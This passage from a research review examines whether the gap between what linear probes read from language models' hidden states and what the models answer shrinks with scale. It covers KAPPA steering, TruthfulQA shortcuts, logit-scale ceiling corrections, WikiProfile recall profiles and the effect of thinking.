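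The link between angle and disagreement may also result partly from the method. The two probes learn from the same hidden states and differ only in their labels. On an easy test, the model usually chooses the correct option, so the probes receive nearly the same labels and should learn more similar directions than on a hard test, where the labels differ more often.

### How KAPPA changes the choice

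Park and colleagues also tried to make the model follow the knowledge probe. Their method, KAPPA, changes a hidden state h as follows:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p)

W contains the prediction probe's weights, p contains the scores it gives the options, and k contains the knowledge probe's scores. Suppose the prediction probe gives options A and B scores of 3 and 1, while the knowledge probe gives them 0 and 2. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state that turns the prediction scores into 0 and 2. The model's remaining layers then run as usual. In the main experiments, the researchers first multiplied the knowledge scores by 10 or 30, so KAPPA pushed the model toward the knowledge probe's choice much more strongly than matching the original scores would.

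Changing six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3. Qwen's rose from 58.8 to 64.1, only a quarter of the way to its probe's 80.1. The method can also reduce accuracy when the probe is worse than the model. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K's math problems, Qwen3-14B scored 63.5 percent and its probe 56.6, and single-layer KAPPA reduced the model's accuracy to 53.0 percent.

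These experiments show that changing hidden states along the prediction probe's directions affects the model's choice. The model may still not have had the answer beforehand, because KAPPA would also transmit any shortcut the knowledge probe learned from its labeled examples.

TruthfulQA has such shortcuts. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), TurnTrout reports that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, although a working version got only about two-thirds right. One trick is to pick the option that differs most from the others. TruthfulQA's creators acknowledge in *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* that this can work when a model sees all the options at once, which was the setup in Park and colleagues' study.

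The wording of an individual answer can also hint at whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used six features of wording to tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For example, 25 percent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones. Park and colleagues changed the order of the options, which removes clues from position but not from wording.

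The BBQ gap may have a similar source. About half of the questions in that test call for the answer "undetermined", but Llama chose it only 13 to 27 percent of the time. The knowledge probe could gain many points by learning to favor that answer, whichever letter it was assigned. The gap would then reflect a bias against "undetermined", much like the threshold error in the logic task, where the bias was toward YES.

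Shortcuts probably don't explain all of KAPPA's effect. KAPPA still raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, from 41.7 to 44.2 percent, when Qwen wrote its own answers without seeing any options. A shortcut that compares options could not have helped there, but the gain was small.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Villuri and colleagues explain how a model can rank answers well and still choose badly, and why a few examples in the prompt can fix the problem. Park and colleagues study what remains of the problem when the model already picks each option about equally often. Both accounts can be right, because a model can have a misplaced threshold on one task and a readout that misses information on another.

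They conflict only if Park and colleagues' gap requires access to hidden states. Their results don't settle this, because the study compares the knowledge probe only with the option the model chose. A better test would be to train a small classifier on the model's scores for all the options, using the same labeled examples as the probe. If the classifier closed the gap on TruthfulQA, the missing answers would be in the output scores.

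*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the gap would not close completely. Across 11 models, its probes separated true from false TruthfulQA answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. They far outperformed P(True) there but only tied with it on ordinary question sets, which matches the large gap on TruthfulQA and the tiny one on MMLU in Park and colleagues' study. Wording explains part of the probes' success, but the six wording features in *Judging by the Cover* reached an AUROC of only 0.715. Probes pick up more of the wording than those six features do, so knowledge may not explain all of the remaining difference.

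The threshold explanation doesn't account for the results of Gekhman and colleagues because changing the threshold, like recalibrating, doesn't change the order of the answers. Their output scores also included P(True), for which the model judges each answer directly.

The Volvo B58 question shows both kinds of failure. Gemma's P(True) was above 0.9 for the correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", but also for "BMW" and "BMW Group", so the model would have accepted both wrong answers as true. A threshold strict enough to reject "BMW" would also reject "Volvo", which scored lower, and no threshold could separate "BMW Group" from "Volvo Buses", because they had the same score.

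Llama fits Villuri and colleagues' account better than Gemma does, because P(True) captured most of what Llama's probe found. Gemma's gap was much larger, but it does not prove that the output scores lack the answer, because P(True) depends on how researchers phrase the question. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment with arbitrary labels, changing the answer words reversed an otherwise excellent ranking. Repeating Gekhman and colleagues' comparison with several phrasings of P(True) would show how much of Gemma's gap remains.

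## The case that the gap narrows with scale

If misplaced thresholds and awkward answer formats cause much of the gap, it should shrink as models grow, because larger models usually handle both better. Most studies that compare sizes within one family do find a smaller gap in the larger model. But how much it shrinks depends on what counts as the model's answer, and some of the shrinkage occurs because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. If a probe already scores near that limit, the gap must narrow as the model's output improves.

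### Why a larger model might say more of what it knows

The readout seems to improve with size. On their logic task, Villuri and colleagues measured how far apart valid and invalid conclusions lie along the direction that the readout uses. In Qwen3-0.6B, this separation was 75 percent of the separation along the probe's direction. In Qwen3-4B, the two directions separated the conclusions equally well. The larger model also had a better-placed threshold. Even before post-training, its margins were off by only 0.2 standard deviations, and it answered 91.4 percent of the questions correctly.

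Larger models also handle the format of a question better. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests knowledge of grammar both from the probabilities a model gives to text and by asking the model in a prompt. For Google's Gemma 3 models before post-training, in the best-resourced languages, the first method scored 47.3 percentage points higher than the second at 1 billion parameters and 7.0 points higher at 27 billion. Both methods use only outputs, so a gap that shrinks with size can arise from the format alone.

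A larger model may also be better at judging its own answers, which would bring more of its knowledge into its output scores.

### Self-evaluation in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues made the best-known early case that the gap narrows with scale. On multiple-choice questions, their larger models gave probabilities that more closely matched how often each option was right. When models wrote their own answers and then judged them, the answers they rated more likely true than false were much more accurate than their answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. The researchers concluded that models' ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

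This finding supports narrowing only if P(True) counts as something the model says. If it does, more of the model's knowledge reaches its outputs as it grows, and a probe should add less. If only the written answer counts, the gap widens when a model's judgment improves faster than its answers. Kadavath and colleagues did not compare P(True) with a probe on an unchanged model, so their results cannot show whether the gap, as this report defines it, narrowed or widened.

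"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested a score somewhat like a probe, called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. It sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model, then trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. Models trained only on trivia could also predict their success on other tasks, and larger models generally did this better. At 52 billion parameters, the AUROC of these predictions was 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.61 on completing stories. However, the training adjusted the whole model, so P(IK) measures what a model can learn to report about itself, which may be more than it already reports.

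Even the 52-billion-parameter model still had trouble with one question format. When the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", the model chose it too rarely, and giving it twenty worked examples did not correct the bias.

### Naming the gods of ten cultures

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* compares model sizes within more families than any other study of the gap described here. Its 18 open models range from 1.2 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers took 27 roles from an index of folklore, such as the supreme sky god, and recorded who fills each role in ten mythologies. To measure what a model knows, they gave it sentences like "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained a linear probe to identify the culture. To measure what it says, they named the culture and the role and asked for the god.

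The researchers also ran a multiple-choice version, in which the model picks from ten names that fill the same role, one from each culture. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, the same as for the probe. The table shows the probe's accuracy minus each kind of output accuracy, for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Family and sizes | Probe accuracy | Gap when the model writes the name | Gap when the model picks the name |
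|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1.2B to 8B | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.14 |
| Phi 4, 3.8B to 14B | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.31 → 0.00 |
| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.20 → −0.26 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 34B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.35 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

When models write the name, the gap shrinks a little in all five families but stays large in most. When they pick the name, the gap disappears in the largest Phi, Gemma and Yi models. It remains in Llama and Qwen2.5, whose largest models here have only 8 and 7 billion parameters. On a straight line through the two Llama sizes, the gap would close at about 15 billion parameters for picking, but only after more than seven further tenfold increases in size for writing. These lines are not forecasts, but they show how much the apparent effect of scale depends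 on whether models write or pick the name.

The smallest Llama did badly at picking partly because it could not follow the format, so the table exaggerates how fast the gap closes across the Llama models. For the largest Gemma, the paper gives two accuracies for written names, 0.43 and 0.36. The table uses 0.43. With 0.36, the writing gap hardly changes, going from 0.34 to 0.33.

The writing gap is also a comparison between two different tasks. The probe is given the name and has to identify the culture, while the model has to recall the name. A classifier given only the name's spelling already gets 60 percent of the cultures right. The model could recognize a name as Finnish without being able to recall the Finnish sky god's name, so the probe's success does not show that the model had stored the name it failed to write.

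The researchers nevertheless conclude that the knowledge is present and that the loss happens when the model generates an answer. When a model got a name wrong in all five phrasings of a question, the wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time, which fits guessing better than it fits their conclusion. But accepting a right answer in either English or a language associated with the culture raised success by 8 percentage points, and a control with more English phrasings showed that the gain came from the change of language. The models could therefore produce at least some of the missing names.

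Gemma's negative gap is a reason to doubt the probe. The 31-billion-parameter model picked the right name 95 percent of the time, while its probe identified the right culture 69 percent of the time. A gap can disappear because the output has come to reflect all the relevant information in the model, or because the probe never measured most of that information.

### One set of questions at three sizes

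Park and colleagues offer a closer match between probe and output, because both choose among the same options. They tested three Qwen3 models on TruthfulQA, with these results in percent:

| | 4B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
| Answer accuracy | 56.5 | 71.6 | 79.5 |
| Gap in points | 22.2 | 14.2 | 9.6 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the probe gained about 10 points and the answers gained 23, so the gap fell by more than half. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two OLMo models, with the answers improving while the probe's score stayed flat.

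Factors other than size may explain part of the trend. Park and colleagues suggest that small models can pick up knowledge through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, without gaining the ability to use it reliably. Distillation is not the whole explanation, since they also report a gap of 28.8 points in Mistral 7B, which was not distilled. The clues in TruthfulQA's wording could also exaggerate the gap at 4 billion parameters, because a probe that learns them has the largest advantage over a model that answers poorly.

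The pattern was different on multiple-choice versions of GSM8K math problems. At 4 billion parameters, the probe and the model's answers scored about the same, at 46.7 and 47.1 percent. At 14 billion, the answers scored 6.9 points higher. There was no gap to narrow because the probe did not outperform the answers at either size, and the model's later layers evidently did computation that the probe missed.

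Villuri and colleagues' logic task lets us compare several outputs at once. The table's first three rows are AUROCs or differences between AUROCs, and the last two are percentages of right answers.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
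| Free reply | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |

As the models get larger, the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappears, and forced choices improve at each step. Free replies get worse between 4 and 8 billion parameters because the 8-billion-parameter model did not always follow the instruction to answer in one word. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 left out both YES and NO and were counted as wrong. It was right in 93.7 percent of the rest. A researcher who looked only at free replies would wrongly report that the gap had closed and then reopened.

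Even a small advantage for the probe can matter on questions the model gets wrong. Qwen3-4B answered 82 questions incorrectly, and a probe trained on other patterns of deduction got 63.4 percent of those right. The comparison across model sizes is slightly uneven because the researchers applied the probe at the answer token in the smallest model and at the last prompt token in the two larger ones.

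### When the probe runs out of room

The main objection to all these results is that once the probe is close to perfect, a gap measured in percentage points has to shrink as the answers improve. Suppose that in a small model the probe is right 90 percent of the time and the answers are right 60 percent of the time. In a larger model, the probe reaches 99 percent and the answers reach 93. The gap falls from 30 points to 6, but the probe could gain at most 10 points, so even a perfect probe would have left a gap of only 7.

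Researchers can check for this ceiling effect by converting each accuracy to the logit scale, which has no upper limit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

"Logit" is also the name for a token's output score, but here p is an accuracy, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of being right. In the small model, the probe's odds are 9 to 1 and the answers' odds are 1.5 to 1, so their logits are 2.20 and 0.41, a gap of 1.79. In the larger model, the odds are 99 to 1 and about 13 to 1, so the logits are 4.60 and 2.59, a gap of 2.01. The gap shrank by four-fifths in percentage points but grew slightly in logits, because the probe's odds went from 6 times the answers' odds to about 7.5 times.

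The gap in percentage points shows how many more answers would be right if the model did as well as the probe, which is what a user would notice. Logits help show whether the gap has narrowed by more than the 100 percent ceiling requires. But they are sensitive to small changes near that ceiling, where a rise from 99.0 to 99.5 percent counts as much as a rise from 50 to about 67.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, show that a probe's error can keep falling at a steady rate as models grow, even while its AUROC seems to level off near its maximum of 1. They trained probes to tell true statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", from versions with the wrong answer swapped in. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, the probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Each doubling in size cut the error by about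 14 percent. On their fitted curve, that adds 0.025 to the AUROC between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters but only about 0.01 between 36 and 72 billion.

They did not measure the models' own answers, but if the readable signal keeps improving, a gap narrows only when the output improves faster. Their probes also needed far fewer labels in large models. Covering half the distance from guessing to the best achievable score took about 8,200 labels in the smallest model and about 240 in the largest. A study that trains every probe on a few hundred examples may therefore underestimate what small models know, which would make their gap look too small and hide some of the narrowing.

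The published accuracies are enough to recompute three of the gaps above. The last column divides the gap by the output's errors, as in the invented example near the start of the report.

| Comparison | Raw gap | Gap in logits | Gap relative to the output's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written names, Llama 1.2B to 8B | 0.70 → 0.63 | 3.6 → 3.1 | 77% → 84% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 4B to 32B | 0.22 → 0.10 | 1.05 → 0.75 | 51% → 47% |
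| Probe against margin, Qwen3 0.6B to 8B | 0.08 → 0.01 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 67% → 40% |

All three gaps still narrow when measured in logits, so the ceiling does not fully explain the narrowing. The logit gap for written names also falls in the other four families. But the narrowing is smaller than it looks in points. On TruthfulQA, the gap fell by 57 percent in points and 29 percent in logits. Relative to the remaining errors, the TruthfulQA gap hardly changed, and Llama's gap for written names grew.

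### Sixteen models and seven questions about letters

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, planned for the ceiling. They asked 16 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, about the letters in English words and gave three worked examples in each prompt. The table shows the average gap between probe and model accuracy for the three smallest models and for the three largest, and the correlation between the gap and model size across all 16. A negative correlation means the gap narrows as models get larger.

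| Question about a word | Gap, smallest | Gap, largest | Correlation, raw | Correlation, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 0.424 | 0.013 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.135 | 0.076 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Number of letters | 0.237 | 0.039 | −0.63 | −0.65 |
| Letter at a given position | 0.029 | −0.004 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| Letter before a given letter | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
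| Occurrences of a given letter | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Number of different letters | 0.139 | 0.148 | −0.06 | −0.28 |

The raw last-letter gap closes almost completely with scale. But the probe scores 99 to 100 percent in the largest models, so it has almost no room to improve, and in logits the trend is weak enough to be due to chance. Acharya and colleagues had committed beforehand to claiming a narrowing only if the logit correlation was significant and at least 0.4 in size, so they dropped the claim. The gap for word length narrowed in both raw and logit terms, while the gap for the letter before a given letter grew in both. After correction for 21 tests, only the raw last-letter trend remained significant. Acharya and colleagues conclude that no single trend fits all the tasks.

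These results don't rule out an effect of size. Five of the seven logit correlations are negative, and 16 models from seven families can reveal only strong trends. The clearest case of widening is also the least reliable, because in only half the models did the probe for the letter before another one beat a baseline given only the word. Each probe was also trained on hundreds of labeled examples, while the model was given three. Small models may be worse at working out the task from so few, which would enlarge their gaps for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

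Acharya and colleagues also found that whether knowledge seems to grow with scale can depend on where they probe the model. They placed each word in a sentence that contained no question about it and probed the word's own tokens. The last letter was readable there in every model, with no reliable increase with size. The signal did grow with size at the point where the model is about to answer a question. It was weaker there than at the word itself in Qwen3-0.6B, but stronger in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Larger models thus have more readable information where they need it to answer, which is another reason to expect better outputs from much the same stored knowledge. The linear probes cannot show whether this comes from extra computation or only from a format that is easier to read.

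### More training instead of more parameters

A model can also improve through longer training at a fixed size, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) found that the gap grew in this case. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout their training. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting words and then asks which task goes with one of the names. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to keep track of the pairs.

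As the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained, the probe's accuracy rose from 26.1 to 97.2 percent, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61.0 percent. The gap grew by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in training. A 410-million-parameter model showed no clear trend.

Some of that widening is the reverse of the ceiling effect. Early in training, neither the probe nor the model can do the task, so the gap starts small and can do little except grow. The same would apply to a series of model sizes that starts with models too weak for the task. One study could then find that the gap widens and another that it narrows because they cover different parts of the same curve.

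Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether the growing gap reflects information missing from the output scores. They trained one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the model's scores for the 25 possible answers. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the two classifiers did not detectably differ. This agrees with Villuri and colleagues' view that the scores contain most of what a probe finds, but the test is weak because the classifiers were right only 14 and 18 percent of the time. Picking at random among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 17 percent of the time.

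The correct task did move up the model's ranking during training. When the model answered wrongly in that test, the correct task had the second-highest score 5 percent of the time early in training and 22 percent of the time at the end. The gap between probe and answer can therefore grow even as the model gets closer to answering correctly.

Parts of the study are hard to verify because the code behind its results for the OLMo-2 family is missing and several newer analyses rely on files that are not yet public. The comparison of the two classifiers covers only one training run and one prompt wording that the classifiers had not seen.

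Post-training changed models' answers substantially without any change in size. In OLMo-2-7B, the first stage of post-training cut wrong answers from 194 to 58 out of 400. In Olmo-3-7B, 2,400 steps of further training on programming tasks lowered accuracy on the same kind of question from 59 to 51 percent. Models of different sizes have often had different post-training too, so shifts this large could easily be mistaken for an effect of scale.

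### How far the trend might extend

These models are small compared with today's leading systems. In the comparisons above, the largest model with both a probe result and an output result has 34 billion parameters. Acharya and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues up to 8 billion. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Outside researchers cannot run probes on closed models.

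The leading systems also usually think before they answer, but the size comparisons here mostly measured immediate answers. The mythology study switched thinking off in the models that had it. On Villuri and colleagues' logic task, even the smallest model matched its probe when it could think first. A trend in immediate answers may therefore be weak evidence of how much of a large model's knowledge reaches its final answer after thinking.

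## The case that the gap persists or grows with scale

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether larger models report more of what they detect. They trained OpenAI models of several sizes to write answers, judge whether an answer has a flaw, and describe the flaw. The main task was to summarize the parts of a passage relevant to a question. A model can recognize that its own answer is poor if it judges better than it writes, and it can detect flaws without describing them if it judges better than it criticizes.

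Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their answers were harder to criticize. But the models were better at judging answers than at criticizing them, and this gap did not appear to shrink with size. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in a critique.

This is only loosely a gap between knowing and saying, because a judgment is itself an output. Judging an answer also requires less than criticizing it, since a model might judge from the answer's general quality that it is flawed without having located a flaw.

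### Encoding a fact and recalling it

Calderon and colleagues make the most detailed case that a gap remains in the largest models. Starting from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts that a reader could not guess from the preceding text and write questions about them. They used web searches to discard questions with more than one possible answer. The resulting test, WikiProfile, has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts. They gave it to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading models.

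A fact counts as encoded if a model passes at least one of the two tasks that include the Wikipedia passage, and as known if it passes all four questions asked without the passage. Each model answers every question eight times, and refusals and answers too vague to grade do not count. The researchers always test encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks could work out a fact it had never stored. They test knowledge with and without thinking, which produces five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each.

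| Profile | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 85.2 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 13.0 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 0.5 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 0.9 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
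| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 encoded 95 percent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 percent. Without thinking, GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall 34 percent of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent between 1 and 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that in this family, scale increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access.

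### Three ways to count the unrecalled facts

Whether that conclusion holds depends on the denominator. The next table gives the facts that a model encodes but does not know without thinking (the second and third profiles above) as a share of all facts, of encoded facts, and of facts the model does not know without thinking. The percentages exclude facts without enough gradable answers, which made up 10 percent of the total for the smallest Gemma and no more than about 5 percent for the others.

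| Model | Encoded | Unrecalled, share of all facts | Unrecalled, share of encoded facts | Unrecalled, share of facts not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 94 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 76 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 40.2 | 63 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 53 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 42.7 | 51 | 72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 29.9 | 31 | 87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 39.3 | 47 | 70 |
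| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 35 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 46.1 | 51 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 31.1 | 32 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 24.0 | 25 | 90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 26 | 93 |

Unrecalled facts triple as a share of all facts in the Gemma family, but the growth stops at 12 billion parameters. Between 12 and 27 billion, the encoded share and the directly recalled share both rise by 12.6 points. Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but the names suggest which model in each pair is larger. The larger model has fewer unrecalled facts in three of the four pairs, and slightly more in the Gemini 3 pair.

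Measured as a share of encoded facts, the gap instead shrinks with scale. The smallest Gemma recalls about one in sixteen of the facts it has encoded, and the largest recalls almost half. This improvement probably understates the effect of size, because the facts that only a larger model encodes are likely to be more obscure, and obscure facts are harder to recall. So scale did improve access to stored facts in this family, contrary to what the researchers' summary suggests.

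Their broader claim that recall is now the bottleneck holds up better. Among the facts a model doesn't know without thinking, the share it has encoded rises from 14 percent in the smallest Gemma to about 90 percent in the leading models. Once a model has encoded nearly all the facts on the test, almost all its remaining failures must be in recall.

### How the definitions shape the curve

The stricter test for knowing can by itself make the gap grow and then shrink. A model could have the same independent chance of passing each of the six tests of a fact, so the passage wouldn't help it and reversing the question wouldn't hurt it. It would still seem to have a recall problem.

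| Chance of passing each test | Encoded: passes at least one of two | Known: passes all four | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.01% | 19 |
| 50% | 75% | 6% | 69 |
| 80% | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| 95% | 99.8% | 81% | 18 |

In practice, a model that passes one test of a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the effect is weaker than in the table, which assumes the results are independent. The measured gap still has a similar shape, rising across the smaller Gemma models and mostly falling across the stronger closed ones.

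Reversed questions account for much of the remaining gap. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent and both reversed questions for 74 percent, but all four for only about 65 percent. Counting only direct questions would therefore reduce the share of encoded facts it failed to recall from 35 to 17 percent. Rephrasing matters less. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings in 104 tests and found no significant difference in success rates. A model could still answer one phrasing of a question correctly and the other incorrectly, and that fact would count as unknown because all four answers must be correct.

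The researchers also argue that recall is a distinct weakness because it depends more than encoding does on a fact's popularity. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent from the most-viewed pages and 63.3 percent from the least-viewed, a difference of 21 points. But the encoding rates were so close to 100 percent that they had almost no room to differ. The odds of encoding were about 12 times higher for the popular facts, while the odds of recall were only about 3 times higher. The factor of 12 is unreliable because it rests on roughly two popular facts that the model failed to encode. Even so, the percentages do not establish that popularity matters more for recall.

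Both of the study's measures come from the model's outputs, not from probes. It shows that a model can state a fact after reading the passage it came from but fail to state it when asked without that passage. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the hidden knowledge that probes find is of this kind, and that the right context would bring it out. Gemma 3's weights are public, so researchers could check whether a probe ranks the right answers first for facts the model fails to recall, and whether this happens more often in larger versions.

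### What thinking recovers

Much of the gap in the leading models disappears when they think before answering. Thinking let models trained for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. GPT-5 recovered 64 percent, which cut the share of its encoded facts that it could not recall from 35 to 13 percent. Thinking helped with fewer than 20 percent of the facts the models had not encoded, so it mostly brought out stored facts.

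Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points on facts from the least-viewed pages and by 11 points on facts from the most-viewed pages. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the difference between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Within the Gemma family, thinking also helped larger models more. Google had not trained these models to think, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step. The smallest model then recovered 4 percent of the facts it had encoded but not recalled, and the largest recovered 21 percent. From the smallest model to the largest, the unrecalled share of encoded facts fell from 94 to 53 percent without thinking and from 91 to 41 percent with it.

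Some of Gemma's gain may be luck. Step-by-step reasoning made the three larger versions more likely to give a right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it almost every time, as would happen if reasoning simply made the answers more varied. Models trained to think improved on both measures, which more varied guessing cannot explain. For all models, the recovery figures don't count facts that a model could recall without thinking but not when it thought.

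In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether filler text in place of thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Flash only because the model works better in its thinking mode. They compared a single "Let me think." with the same words repeated to the length of the original thinking. The longer filler helped more, so the extra computation itself was useful. On SimpleQA-Verified, it raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, though the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

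Giving the model facts from its own earlier thinking, as in the kings of Nepal example, recovered most of the gain even with thinking switched off. But false statements in its thinking made a false final answer more likely, so recalling facts this way can also mislead a model.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a much smaller benefit from thinking. Its "probes" are 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, rather than classifiers. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking. Accuracy rose in 18 of them, and the average change was only 2.3 points, ranging from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. The benefit was greatest at middling levels of obscurity and vanished at the highest, which fits the view that thinking retrieves stored facts but does not add new ones.

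The two results seem to conflict partly because Li's average covers all questions, including those about facts a model never stored or could already recall. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since thinking raised the share of all WikiProfile facts that GPT-5 knew from 62 to 84 percent. The all-four rule probably explains some of the rest, because it magnifies small gains. If a model's chance of passing each question rises from 90 to 95 percent and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four rises from 66 to 81 percent.

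Some models in Li's study refused more often when thinking, which also lowered the average because a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer. Thinking still helped individual models a great deal. On the second most obscure level, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 16.5 to 46.4 percent.

### Grammar and the nearest noun

Scale may help less when a model has a strong habit of giving a different answer from the one it knows internally. A simple test of this uses grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A reader who always picks the noun nearest to "leave" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong.

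Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. They used two formats: a question about who leaves, and a choice between two paraphrases. They compared the models' choices with those of a linear probe trained to identify the right person. The table shows the probe's accuracy minus the model's for two post-trained Qwen3 models.

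| Sentence type and format | 0.6 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "Told", question | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| "Told", paraphrase | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| "Promised", question | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| "Promised", paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In the paraphrase format, the larger model is nearly perfect on "told" sentences but right on only 58 percent of "promised" sentences, while the probe is right on all of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that scale closes the gap only where the nearest-noun habit gives the right answer. The question-format results don't fit that conclusion, because there the "promised" gap shrinks by two-thirds with size and is hardly bigger than the "told" gap in the larger model.

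The order of the options may explain much of the remaining difference. Lu and colleagues repeated the choice task with the options in both orders and averaged the results. The 14-billion-parameter model then got 94 to 96 percent of "promised" sentences right, slightly better than its score on "told" sentences. Measured against the same probe, the gap is about 5 points, compared with 26 to 40 points for the small model. Lu and colleagues dismiss option order as an explanation, citing the small model's results, where averaging made little difference. A third scoring method, without averaging, still left the larger model at 50 percent on "promised" sentences, so the nearest-noun habit may play some part.

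The probe's scores are also weaker evidence of knowledge in the smaller models. All eight German "promised" sentences use the same verb, and some English and Chinese verbs recur, so a probe could learn which verbs go with which answer. When probes were tested on verbs missing from their training data, the larger model's probe still got most "promised" sentences right (94 percent in the standard setup), but the smaller models' probes did much worse. Some of what looks like knowledge in the small models was therefore information about particular verbs, so their gap is probably overstated, and this may account for part of the apparent narrowing in the question format.

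With 24 sentences of each type, one sentence changes an accuracy by 4 points. The probe score is also the highest across many layers and token combinations, which favors the probe at every model size.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang provide the best evidence for a gap that stays the same at every size. Their test has 80 yes-or-no questions whose answers contradict common sense, like the one about smoking and lung cancer. They trained the probe only on questions whose answers agree with common sense. The table shows percentages for the post-trained Qwen2.5 models. The last column, from a separate check, gives the share of questions the model answered with "Yes", which would be 47.5 percent if every answer were correct.

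| Parameters | Probe accuracy | Answer accuracy | Gap in points | "Yes" answers |
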